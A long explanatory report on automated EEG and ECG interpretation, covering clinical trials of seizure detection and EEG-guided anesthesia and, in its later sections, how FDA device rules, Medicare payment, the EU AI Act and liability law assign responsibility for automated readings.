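### Replacing the expert or sorting the expert's work

Sándor Beniczky, who led the SCORE-AI study, proposed two uses for the network in a podcast that The Hospitalist quotes. It could work "in place of experts in underprivileged areas" or help physicians "preselect or prescore recordings" when they have too many to read. In the published paper, which AJMC quotes, his group also hoped the network would reduce misreadings and the unnecessary treatment that follows.

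The same errors have different consequences in the two settings. Take 1,000 routine EEGs, 150 of them with epileptiform discharges, and the network's accuracy in the 60-EEG comparison:

| Network's result | Recordings | With no expert available | With an expert who reads the flagged EEGs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 130 | A local doctor may start treatment | The expert confirms the finding sooner |
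| Wrongly flagged | 85 | A local doctor may treat a patient without epilepsy | The expert can reject the finding |
| Missed | 20 | The patient may go untreated | The expert finds it later, but only if someone still reads the rest |

In a region without experts, the alternative to the network is a doctor with little EEG training or no EEG at all, and a network somewhat worse than a neurologist could easily be better than either. But the local doctor can't check the network's reading, and a "normal" result may lead the doctor to wrongly rule out epilepsy in a patient with typical seizures. The clinic also needs an EEG machine, a full set of electrodes and a technician who can make a clean recording. The network's developers excluded infants under three months and critically ill patients, so its accuracy for these groups is unproven.

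The SCORE-AI validations compared the network's readings with other readings or diagnoses. None tested this use by treating patients on the basis of an unreviewed report. A trial could assign clinics without an EEG expert to receive either the network's report immediately or a distant expert's report days later. After a year, the investigators could count seizures, patients on unnecessary drugs and patients with untreated epilepsy.

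*The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 plan, suggests a more cautious approach in which first EEGs are recorded outside hospitals, software screens them, and selected cases are sent to trained experts. The plan describes such software as particularly suited to recognizing EEGs without epileptiform discharges.

In the example, an expert who read only the flagged EEGs would have 215 to read instead of 1,000. Of the other 785, about one in 39 would contain discharges that nobody had seen. The network's negative readings would then be autonomous. If the expert still read all 1,000, the network would change only the order in which they were read, which would help urgent patients but save little work.

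The commercial version, autoSCORE, is officially closer to a sorting tool than to a replacement for human readers. A summary by Innolitics describes it as a tool that assists clinical workflow but does not provide information for diagnosis. In July 2026, its owner, Natus, added it to EEG software sold in Europe and other markets, according to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (2026).

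### Experts who review only the marked waves

Kural and colleagues tested a more detailed division of work between detectors and experts on the same 60 recordings. Each older detector marked possible spikes and grouped similar ones. Instead of reading the whole recording, the three experts then checked whether each group met the six IFCN criteria for an epileptiform discharge.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average time per recording |
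|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 93.3% | 73.3% | 160 seconds |
| Experts review Encevis's marks | 93.3% | 93.3% | 118 seconds |
| Experts review Persyst's marks | 76.7% | 96.7% | 59 seconds |
| Experts review SpikeNet's marks | 56.7% | 96.7% | 14 seconds |

The experts easily rejected most of the false detections. For Persyst, this reduced the number of patients wrongly classified as having epilepsy from 29 to one. A detector that is useless on its own can therefore help a reader, much as Gotman argued about his seizure detector in 1982.

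The experts also made fewer false positives when they reviewed the waves the software had marked than when they read the whole recording. Kural's group thinks this is probably because the experts had to apply the IFCN criteria to the marked waves but relied on their own judgment when they read everything. The study can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the software, because the experts didn't also apply the criteria to the whole recordings.

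The detectors' misses explain only some of the lost sensitivity. SpikeNet flagged 20 of the 30 patients with epilepsy, so the experts could not recognize the other ten, and they rejected three of the 20. Persyst flagged all 30, but the experts accepted only 23. They had recognized 28 when they read the full recordings. When reviewing the detections, they may have applied the criteria too strictly or needed to see more of the recording to judge a doubtful wave.

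Encevis gave the best result, reading 56 of 60 recordings correctly, but the confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%. Two of the study's authors worked for the institute that makes Encevis.

The time savings were also modest, at 42 to 146 seconds per recording, compared with the roughly 13 minutes a specialist needs for a full report on a 30-minute EEG. Someone must still examine the background for slow waves and other abnormalities, which a reader who sees only possible spikes would miss. The method could save more time on recordings that last hours or days, since one look at a group of similar waves can replace hundreds of separate decisions.

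### Advice on the EEGs of critically ill patients

In intensive care, it is often hard to decide whether an EEG pattern is a seizure. Many very ill patients have periodic discharges, in which a sharp wave recurs at fairly regular intervals, or long runs of rhythmic slow waves. According to one hypothesis, these patterns lie on a continuum with seizures. Experts often disagree about them. In the data that Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) used in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, two raters gave the same label to only 52% of samples.

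Barnett's group built a network that sorts short stretches of EEG into six classes: seizure, two kinds of periodic discharge, two kinds of rhythmic slow activity, and everything else. They used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, labeled by 124 raters.

The network classifies a new EEG sample by comparing it with stored real samples typical of each class. If the new sample closely resembles the stored seizures, the score for "seizure" rises. The user sees the matching examples next to the new tracing and can judge whether they look alike. These comparisons are how the network calculates the score, unlike the explanations from highlighting tools that developers add to a finished network.

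To test the advice, the group invited 13 clinicians who were not EEG specialists, including a nurse, an EEG technician and physicians from several fields, and eight finished the experiment. They classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without, with the first condition chosen at random. Their average accuracy was 71% with help and 47% without, and all eight did better with help. They took longer with help, 32 seconds per sample instead of 25, probably because they had more to look at.

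An improvement of 24 percentage points is large, but the samples were easier than those on a ward. Barnett's group chose samples on which the experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class. Even with the network's help, the clinicians mislabeled 29% of these relatively clear samples, so a hospital could not rely on such clinicians to read the EEG alone.

The experiment also can't show that the explanations mattered, because it compared the full advice with no advice. The clinicians might have done equally well with the network's answer and no matching examples. The explanations would be most valuable when the network is wrong, because a user who sees a poor match could reject the answer. To test this, researchers would have to give wrong answers on purpose, with and without the examples, much as Novotny's group did with ECGs. The test would be realistic, since the network's average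 area under the curve fell from 0.91 at its home hospital to 0.85 at another in Boston.

### Seizure alarms for newborns

Newborns are especially good candidates for automated help because most of their seizures cause no visible movement, and many of their odd movements aren't seizures. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of a program called ANSeR at eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In 2024, *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* described the trial as the only published multicenter randomized trial of automated seizure detection in newborns.

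All the infants had continuous EEG monitoring because doctors suspected seizures or considered them likely. For half of the infants, a bedside laptop also showed the estimated probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when it exceeded 0.5. The staff decided what to do. Two experts later read every recording without knowing the infant's group, and a seizure counted if their markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

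| | EEG with the algorithm | EEG alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infants analyzed | 128 | 130 |
| Infants with seizures | 32 | 38 |
| Of these, recognized by staff | 26 (81.3%) | 34 (89.5%) |
| Infants without seizures whom staff thought had them | 15 of 96 | 10 of 92 |
| Hours that contained a seizure | 268 | 391 |
| Of these, recognized by staff | 177 (66.0%) | 177 (45.3%) |
| Infants with seizures who got a drug at the wrong time | 12 (37.5%) | 12 (31.6%) |
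| Infants without seizures who got a drug | 10 (10.4%) | 4 (4.3%) |

The algorithm did not help staff identify which infants had seizures. They did slightly worse with it, though the difference could have been due to chance. But with the algorithm, they recognized a larger share of the hours in which seizures occurred, by 20.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 37.1).

These results are compatible because staff had to notice only one seizure to identify an infant. At the trial's average rates, if an infant had seizures in ten different hours, staff would notice them in six or seven of those hours with the algorithm and four or five without it. The infant would count as identified either way, but without the algorithm, more seizures would go unnoticed and staff would not consider treating them.

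The extra recognized hours may partly reflect better record keeping. Staff filled in a form every hour and knew which infants had the algorithm, so an alarm could have reminded them to record a seizure they would have noticed anyway but not written down. To reduce this problem, Pavel's group also counted an hour as recognized if the infant received an antiseizure drug in that hour or the next.

The alarm helped most at weekends, when staff recognized 73.2% of seizure hours with it and 36.7% without it. On weekdays the figures were 63.5% and 46.8%. This may be because fewer EEG specialists were available at weekends, which would support using such software in hospitals with little EEG expertise. But the investigators decided on this comparison after the trial, and it includes only 131 weekend seizure hours. They found no similar difference between day and night.

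Pavel's group concluded, on weak evidence, that the algorithm was safe and did not lead to unnecessary treatment. Among infants without seizures, 10.4% received an antiseizure drug with the algorithm and 4.3% without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 percentage points fewer to 13.5 points more with the algorithm. The trial was too small to rule out that the alarms caused an extra one in eight of these infants to receive a drug unnecessarily.

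The threshold may have limited both the benefit and the harm. In an earlier study, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the share of seizures the program detected from 52.6% to 75.0%, but also raised the number of false alarms in 100 hours of monitoring from 4 to 36. The group chose 0.5 because staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Whether the infants benefited is unknown. The typical infant with seizures had 32 minutes of seizures in total with the algorithm and 47 minutes without it, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The paper reports no results for later development. Observational studies link more seizures to worse development, but the brain injury that causes the seizures could also impair development.

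### Seizure burden at the bedside

An emergency department can miss a seizure at night because nobody is there to attach a full set of electrodes. Some hospitals therefore use devices with fewer electrodes, which a nurse can fit quickly, and software that estimates the seizure burden, the share of recent time that the patient has spent in seizures. For example, seizures of one, two and three minutes within an hour add up to a burden of 10%.

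A single percentage is convenient for a doctor who can't read an EEG, but it can make an uncertain judgment look exact. Suppose a patient has discharges at a steady 2.4 per second for an hour, just below the usual seizure threshold of 2.5, with no change in their form or location. A program that applies this threshold reports a seizure burden of 0%. If the discharges speed up to 2.6 per second, it reports 100%, although the patient's brain activity has hardly changed.

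Fewer electrodes also mean that some seizures go unrecorded. Pavel and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which newborns had simultaneous conventional and simplified EEGs, the latter with few channels. The simplified EEG showed only 323 of 426 seizures (76%), and the researchers attributed the 103 misses to the missing electrodes. No software could have found those seizures, because they weren't in the signal. Adults may differ, but a seizure burden of 0% on a reduced EEG can't exclude a seizure elsewhere in the brain.

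*From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a 2026 review of rapid EEG, warns that results from conventional recordings don't apply to these devices. SCORE-AI's outside validation used routine EEGs with a full set of electrodes, so it provides little evidence about how the program performs on emergency recordings with fewer electrodes. Sedation and differences between devices can also make a program less reliable. The review recommends that each hospital validate the software on its own patients before relying on it, and that programs show the stretches of EEG behind an estimate so that someone can check them.

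That check often comes too late to affect the first treatment. If an emergency doctor gives a sedating drug because the screen shows 90%, and a neurologist looks at the tracing an hour later, the reading was autonomous. Treating before the neurologist's review may still be right for a patient who is probably in a prolonged seizure, since delay can be dangerous. But the drugs can impair breathing and make it harder to judge how conscious the patient is, so a false estimate can also do harm.

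### More seizures found, the same number of deaths

Software that detects seizures can help a patient only if finding them leads to better treatment. CERTA, a Swiss trial that Andrea Rossetti and colleagues published in 2020, tested this assumption with EEGs read by human experts rather than software. It enrolled critically ill adults with reduced consciousness and no recent seizure. One group had continuous EEG for 30 to 48 hours, and the other had two routine EEGs of about 20 minutes each.

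Continuous EEG found seizures in roughly three times as many patients as the comparison method did. After six months, 89 of the 182 patients in the continuous EEG group had died, compared with 88 of 182 in the other group.

The illness that damaged the brain probably explains much of this. A patient whose brain went without oxygen during a cardiac arrest may have seizures because of the injury and die of it even if drugs stop every seizure. Some seizures may also do little additional damage, and strong antiseizure drugs have risks.

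The number of patients who could benefit was also small. If continuous EEG found treatable seizures in ten more patients out of every 100, and treatment saved one of those ten, mortality would fall by one percentage point, a change too small for CERTA to have detected. CERTA's confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.83 to 1.26, or from about 8 fewer to 13 more deaths per 100 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

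CERTA also excluded patients who had recently had a seizure, and these patients may have more to gain from monitoring. In the patients it included, even a perfect automated reader could only find the same seizures as the experts who read the continuous EEGs, but sooner and at lower cost. A trial of such a reader would need to show that earlier treatment improves outcomes, and would need far more than 364 patients.

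### Anesthesia guided by an EEG number

The largest outcome trials of an automated EEG reading took place in operating rooms. A monitor uses a forehead sensor to record the EEG and computes an index from it, usually the bispectral index, which runs from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anesthesiologists commonly aim for 40 to 60. They don't normally check how the monitor calculated the index, but they remain responsible for the anesthetic dose and also watch the patient's blood pressure, pulse and movements.

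Observational studies had linked deep anesthesia, indicated by a very low index, to more delirium (sudden confusion after surgery) and more deaths. ENGAGES, an American trial that Wildes and colleagues published in 2019, tested whether anesthesiologists could prevent delirium by using the EEG to avoid unnecessarily deep anesthesia. It randomly assigned 1,232 people aged 60 or over to EEG-guided or usual care during major surgery.

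Anesthesiologists guided by the monitor gave less anesthetic, and the median time with a suppressed EEG, in which brain activity partly or wholly disappears, fell from 13 minutes to 7. Delirium was still more common in the guided group (26.0%) than in the usual-care group (23.0%), though the difference could have been due to chance. More patients in the guided group also moved during surgery.

However, 4 patients in the guided group died within 30 days, compared with 19 in the other group. Chance probably explains at least part of this difference, because mortality was not the trial's main outcome and preventing almost four in five deaths would be an extraordinary effect for a slight reduction in anesthetic.

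BALANCED, an international trial that Short and colleagues published the same year, was better suited to answer this question because it had 6,644 patients and its main outcome was death within a year. Every anesthesiologist had the monitor, and the groups differed only in the target index, which was 50 for lighter anesthesia and 35 for deeper anesthesia. After one year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.07), so lighter anesthesia may have a small benefit or none.

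The anesthesiologists did not fully reach these targets. The typical index was about 47 in one group and 39 in the other, a gap of 8 points instead of 15, which would have made any effect harder to detect. The anesthesiologists may have had good reasons to depart from the targets, such as a fall in a patient's blood pressure. A machine that adjusted the dose automatically would have kept closer to the targets, but it might have failed to account for those reasons.

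The evidence on delirium is mixed. In a smaller study within BALANCED, delirium occurred in 19% of patients with the lighter target and 28% with the deeper one. ENGAGES-Canada, which Deschamps and colleagues published in 2024, again compared EEG-guided anesthesia with usual care, this time in 1,140 older people having heart surgery. Delirium occurred in about 18% of each group. The two trials tested different interventions, so deliberately deep anesthesia may cause some delirium even if a monitor adds little for anesthesiologists who already avoid deep anesthesia.

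## Who is answerable for an automated reading under the rules of 2026

An anesthesiologist who follows an EEG index still answers for the dose of anesthetic. In 2026 most clinicians who use automated readings are similarly responsible for their decisions, although no single law makes them so. Device law limits what a manufacturer may claim for its software, payment rules determine whose work an insurer pays for, and courts decide who compensates a patient after a mistake.

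### Why a program that reads a waveform is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from that regulation. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* sets out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that acquires a signal.
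- It works with information that clinicians already use, such as diagnoses, single test results and published guidelines.
- It offers a clinician options and does not issue a definitive diagnosis or an order.
- It explains its methods and data well enough for the clinician to check the basis of a recommendation.

A program that reads an ECG or EEG fails the first condition. The law firm Frier Levitt gives ECG leads as an example of equipment that acquires a signal. The program therefore remains a device even if a cardiologist reviews everything it prints. For other software, the exemption depends partly on the clinician's ability to check a recommendation.

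The FDA issued its current guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Law firms disagree about how much it changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, whereas Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* says they are more than minor and notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The guidance can't exempt ECG and EEG programs from regulation, because the condition about signals is in the statute.

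Under the guidance, single measurements (such as the vital signs a nurse takes at a visit) generally don't count as a pattern, so a program that receives only "heart rate 72" may be exempt. But a ten-second ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 5,000 voltages per lead, and a program that interprets them is a device.

This boundary can separate two programs that give the same advice. A program that reads a cardiologist's signed report of atrial fibrillation and reminds the doctor to consider an anticoagulant might be exempt. If it finds the atrial fibrillation in the tracing itself, it is a device. The distinction is sensible because a doctor can question a colleague's written diagnosis more easily than a network's interpretation of thousands of voltages.

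### What the intended use says about review

The FDA authorizes a product for an intended use, which states what the output is for, which patients it covers and often who should use it. Four products assign the review to very different people:

| Product | What the output is for | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| autoSCORE, for routine EEGs | Helping an EEG team analyze the recording | A qualified EEG reader |
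| Tempus ECG-PH | A yes-or-no result on signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs | A clinician, together with the original ECG and other tests |
| Apple Watch rhythm notification | Telling the wearer about possible atrial fibrillation | The wearer, who decides whether to see a doctor |
| Public defibrillator | Deciding whether to allow or deliver a shock | Nobody checks the rhythm |

Marketing can suggest that a product works more independently than its intended use allows. HospiMedica's *World's First AI Model Capable of Expert-Level Clinical EEG Interpretation* (2024) describes autoSCORE as comprehensively interpreting EEGs with the accuracy of medical professionals. But the article also says the software is meant to help care teams work more efficiently and consistently, and the summary of its US clearance states that it does not provide information for diagnosis. A hospital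 that replaced its neurologist with autoSCORE because of the headline would be using the software in a way the clearance does not support.

The FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH on August 21, 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The software is intended for people aged 40 or older who have symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain but no known pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries) (Hodson, 2026). It is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and a clinician must interpret the result alongside the original ECG, the patient's symptoms and history, and other tests (Hodson, 2026).

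The clinician can look at the original ECG and reject a result from a noisy tracing or from a patient with a pacemaker, whom the intended use excludes. But the clinician usually can't tell from the ECG whether the network's result about the pressure is correct, which typically takes an echocardiogram and a catheter in the right side of the heart to confirm.

Software on a watch gives its reading directly to the patient, with no clinician in between. FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) placed software that analyzes an optical pulse signal in class II, the middle of the agency's three risk classes. Citeline's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App* reports the same decision for over-the-counter ECG software. Apple warns in its intended use statement that the rhythm feature will not report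 every episode and that the absence of a notification does not rule out disease.

Since 2015 the FDA has required manufacturers of public defibrillators to obtain premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. Close review of the device's program matters because no clinician checks its reading during a cardiac arrest.

A device's intended use binds the manufacturer far more than the doctor, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. If a clinic sends patients for treatment based on an unreviewed ECG flag, the software's clearance remains valid. A court or a medical board would decide whether the clinic was negligent.

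### The class for software that flags heart conditions

Tempus ECG-PH belongs to a class that the FDA created in 2023 for Viz HCM, a program that searches ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an often inherited thickening of the heart muscle. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that a final order formally classifying such software took effect on September 11, 2026, although the classification had applied since August 3, 2023. The order changed little in practice, because other manufacturers could already seek clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one in the class.

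Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven product types in the class, including software for low ejection fraction and for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, the software suggests that a patient may have a single condition and should have further tests. It must not detect arrhythmias, and its output must not be presented as being of diagnostic quality. The class therefore excludes programs that report atrial fibrillation on today's tracing, although it includes a product type for estimating the risk of atrial fibrillation.

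Software in class II must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. The FDA set these for the notification class:

- **Clinical testing.** The manufacturer must test the software on representative real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that did not supply training data. The test must include enough patients from important subgroups, explain how readers established the correct diagnoses, and show consistent output over the full range of inputs. The manufacturer must report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, with results for each site, subgroup and recording system, and justify its performance goals by the risks of follow-up tests.
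- **Software testing.** The manufacturer must describe the model, its inputs and outputs, and the patients it supports. It must test the software in the system where it will run, and explain how different recording hardware, poor signals and user errors affect the results.
- **Human factors.** The manufacturer must assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output in the setting where they will use it.
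- **Labeling.** The label must give the test results, minimum expected performance, compatible hardware, known limitations, and guidance on interpretation and follow-up. It must warn users not to rule out follow-up because the software found nothing, and state that the output does not replace a full evaluation and may not be enough by itself to justify further tests.

These controls make a manufacturer answerable for the software's accuracy and for telling users its limits. They do not require evidence that patients benefit, nor do they require a clinician to look at each flag before someone acts on it.

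The FDA's review of Viz HCM shows how much this class of software depends on follow-up. In the main test, the software had a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%. If 20 of 10,000 people have HCM, it flags about 100 people, only 14 of whom have the disease, and misses the other six who have it. The FDA accepted the false positives because HCM is hard to diagnose and the follow-up tests are routine. In its summary, the FDA also claims that the specificity was high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but specificity doesn't measure how many sick people the software misses.

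The three test hospitals were also close together, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem, Massachusetts. Sensitivity was 73.9% and 70.1% at the Boston-area hospitals and 57.5% in Salem, so a hospital elsewhere could reasonably want a test on its own patients.

The FDA lists overreliance on the output as a risk and uses labeling and human-factors testing to reduce it. In the Viz HCM usability study, 16 clinicians worked through two scenarios. All 16 showed that they understood the output and would not rely on it for a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the flag to review the ECG. The study is weak evidence about automation bias, because the junior doctors in the Brno experiment, who often accepted wrong suggestions, could also have said beforehand that the final diagnosis was theirs.

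The FDA could later ease the requirements for ECG notification software. *CDRH New* (2026), a log from the FDA's device center, lists a September notice about exempting some radiology detection and triage software from premarket notification. That notice concerns images, so ECG notification software still needs clearance.

### A heart-attack alert with a separate authorization

A blocked coronary artery, unlike most cases of HCM, cannot wait for an appointment. In September 2026 Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had authorized its heart attack network, Queen of Hearts, through the De Novo process, a route for devices with no equivalent on the market. The company says the decision created a new classification for AI-ECG models that target acute, life-threatening diagnoses.

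The US authorization covers software that finds signs of an urgent heart attack and notifies clinicians. The company says these cases require urgent review by a cardiologist. A hospital that calls in the team on the alert alone has made the reading autonomous, even if a cardiologist checks it on arrival.

In Europe, the company plans to give the result to the ambulance crew first. On September 30, Powerful Medical (2026) announced a partnership with corpuls, a German manufacturer of ambulance monitors. The result will return to the crew's monitor within seconds, before they choose a hospital, and the hospital team will be able to see it too.

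Using an autonomous reading to choose a hospital may well be better for the patient than driving to one that can't open the artery. But according to the announcement, "the alert arrives validated rather than as a raw ECG", although only the software has analyzed it by then. A tired cardiologist could take "validated" to mean that another person has checked the tracing.

### What Medicare pays for

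American insurers pay separately for recording an ECG and for interpreting it. The American Medical Association, which maintains the country's billing codes, has one code for the tracing (93005), one for the physician's interpretation and report (93010), and one for both (93000). This separation is old; Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, has had different parts for hospital and physician services since it began in the 1960s.

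From 1992, Congress stopped Medicare from paying separately for the interpretation of an ECG that a doctor performed or ordered as part of a visit, but it restored the payment from 1994. In emergency departments, Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of an ECG. It expects a written report and treats a quick look at the tracing as part of the emergency visit. The doctor who acts on the tracing at night and the cardiologist who signs it in the morning may therefore both have a claim to the same fee.

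Physicians can't collect the interpretation fee for the computer's printout alone, so the payment system pays them to confirm the reading whether or not their review improves it. In recent years, Medicare has paid less than $10 for the interpretation of a routine ECG, which gives physicians little financial reason to spend long on a difficult tracing.

Payment for AI-ECG is much higher. Medicare's 2026 hospital outpatient rate is about $136 for each assessment with an assistive AI-ECG algorithm, according to an announcement by the software company HeartSciences (reported in Hodson, 2026). This payment goes to the hospital for the assessment, so it is not directly comparable to the physician's fee, but it gives hospitals a reason to run the software on many patients. The EAGLE trial's alerts produced about five additional diagnoses per 1,000 patients. At Medicare's rate, assessing 1,000 patients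 would cost $136,000, or roughly $27,000 per additional diagnosis, not counting echocardiograms.

Medicare also pays for some ECGs from simplified equipment. AliveCor (2026) says Medicare approved hospital outpatient payment for its handheld Kardia 12L system in 2025, after the AMA created Category III codes in 2024. These temporary codes are used to track new technology, and assigning one does not certify that the technology improves health.

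Since 2022 the AMA has also graded software by the work it does:

| Grade | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without drawing a conclusion | Interprets and reports |
| Augmentative | Analyzes or measures data to give a clinically meaningful output | Interprets and reports |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and draws a conclusion without a physician taking part at the time | Depends on the level of autonomy |

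A program that marks possible spikes on an EEG fits the assistive grade, and one that calculates seizure burden fits the augmentative grade. AI-ECG is harder to classify because the billing language describes it as assistive, even though a network's yes-or-no output about pulmonary hypertension is a conclusion.

The AMA's autonomous grade also covers more than autonomous reading. At its lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or a treatment option, but a physician must put it into effect and can check the recording first. At the highest level, the software starts the patient's management, and a physician must intervene to stop it.

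### Human oversight in Europe

European device law does not require a physician to confirm every automated reading. A manufacturer has to show that its product is safe and performs as intended, and an outside body must assess most diagnostic software before sale. The highest risk class in the EU's Medical Device Regulation includes automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems whose diagnostic function largely determines treatment. Like the FDA, the EU accepts that some devices must act alone and requires more evidence for them before they can be sold.

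The EU's AI Act adds duties of human oversight for high-risk AI. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The law specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

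These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as software for hiring staff. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. A regulator might argue that the earlier date applies to heart-attack alerts in ambulance software, because the AI Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

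The AI Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so effective oversight doesn't have to include a signature on each result. A hospital could let software send alerts immediately while a trained person monitors its errors and can switch it off. This might protect patients better than having a doctor sign a hundred reports without properly checking them, but it would not catch an individual mistake before someone acted on it.

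The AI Act's duties may not apply to some older programs, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Many ECG programs and defibrillators work this way. A neural network and a rule-based program could therefore give a nurse the same wrong reading yet be subject to different oversight rules.

### The physician's name on the report

The main argument for making a named physician answerable is that someone has the authority and a reason to prevent a mistake. A physician can examine the patient, order another test, and explain the decision later. The physician could also lose their license over a mistake, and usually carries insurance that can pay an injured patient. Without a named person, the hospital might blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer might reply that the hospital used the software incorrectly.

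This argument works well when the physician can see the error. For example, a computer may report atrial fibrillation when the tracing shows clear P waves before every beat, which a physician can check with ordinary professional skill. If the physician then prescribes an unnecessary anticoagulant, it seems fair to ask why they did not check the tracing.

Holding the physician responsible works less well when no physician can check the result by eye. Suppose a network flags a breathless patient for pulmonary hypertension, but the ECG looks ordinary. If the doctor orders an invasive test and it causes a complication, a lawyer can ask why the doctor trusted the software. If the doctor ignores the flag and the patient turns out to have the disease, the record contains a warning that the doctor dismissed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone",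 someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

A physician may then order a test for every flag to avoid blame. By Viz HCM's figures, 100 scans would find 14 people with the disease. Fear of a lawsuit would discourage the judgment that clinicians used in EAGLE, where they did not scan every flagged patient.

A physician can still check a flag for a weak heart with an echocardiogram, even if no one can explain how the network produced it. It is therefore fair to hold the physician answerable for responding reasonably to the flag. The manufacturer, and sometimes the hospital, controls the network's error rate and the threshold that determines how many patients it flags. The case for blaming the physician is weakest when the software fails to flag a patient who has the condition.

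American courts divide responsibility less clearly. A manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn by warning the physician rather than the patient, so an instruction on the label to check the result also helps protect the company. Patients can still sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but their chances depend partly on how the FDA reviewed it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, except those based on a violation of federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed more claims over devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one, as Tempus ECG-PH was.

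A new European product liability directive may make it easier for patients to sue over opaque software. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient shows that it is likely. This shifts some of the burden of dealing with opaque software from the patient to the manufacturer, but it doesn't release a physician who used the software carelessly from liability.

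No physician is responsible for a public defibrillator's reading. US law generally protects a bystander who uses the device in good faith, since fear of a lawsuit could discourage people from helping. The device also has premarket approval, so *Riegel* limits claims against its manufacturer. If the program wrongly withholds a shock, the patient's family may be unable to recover damages from anyone, even though the reading directly determined the treatment.
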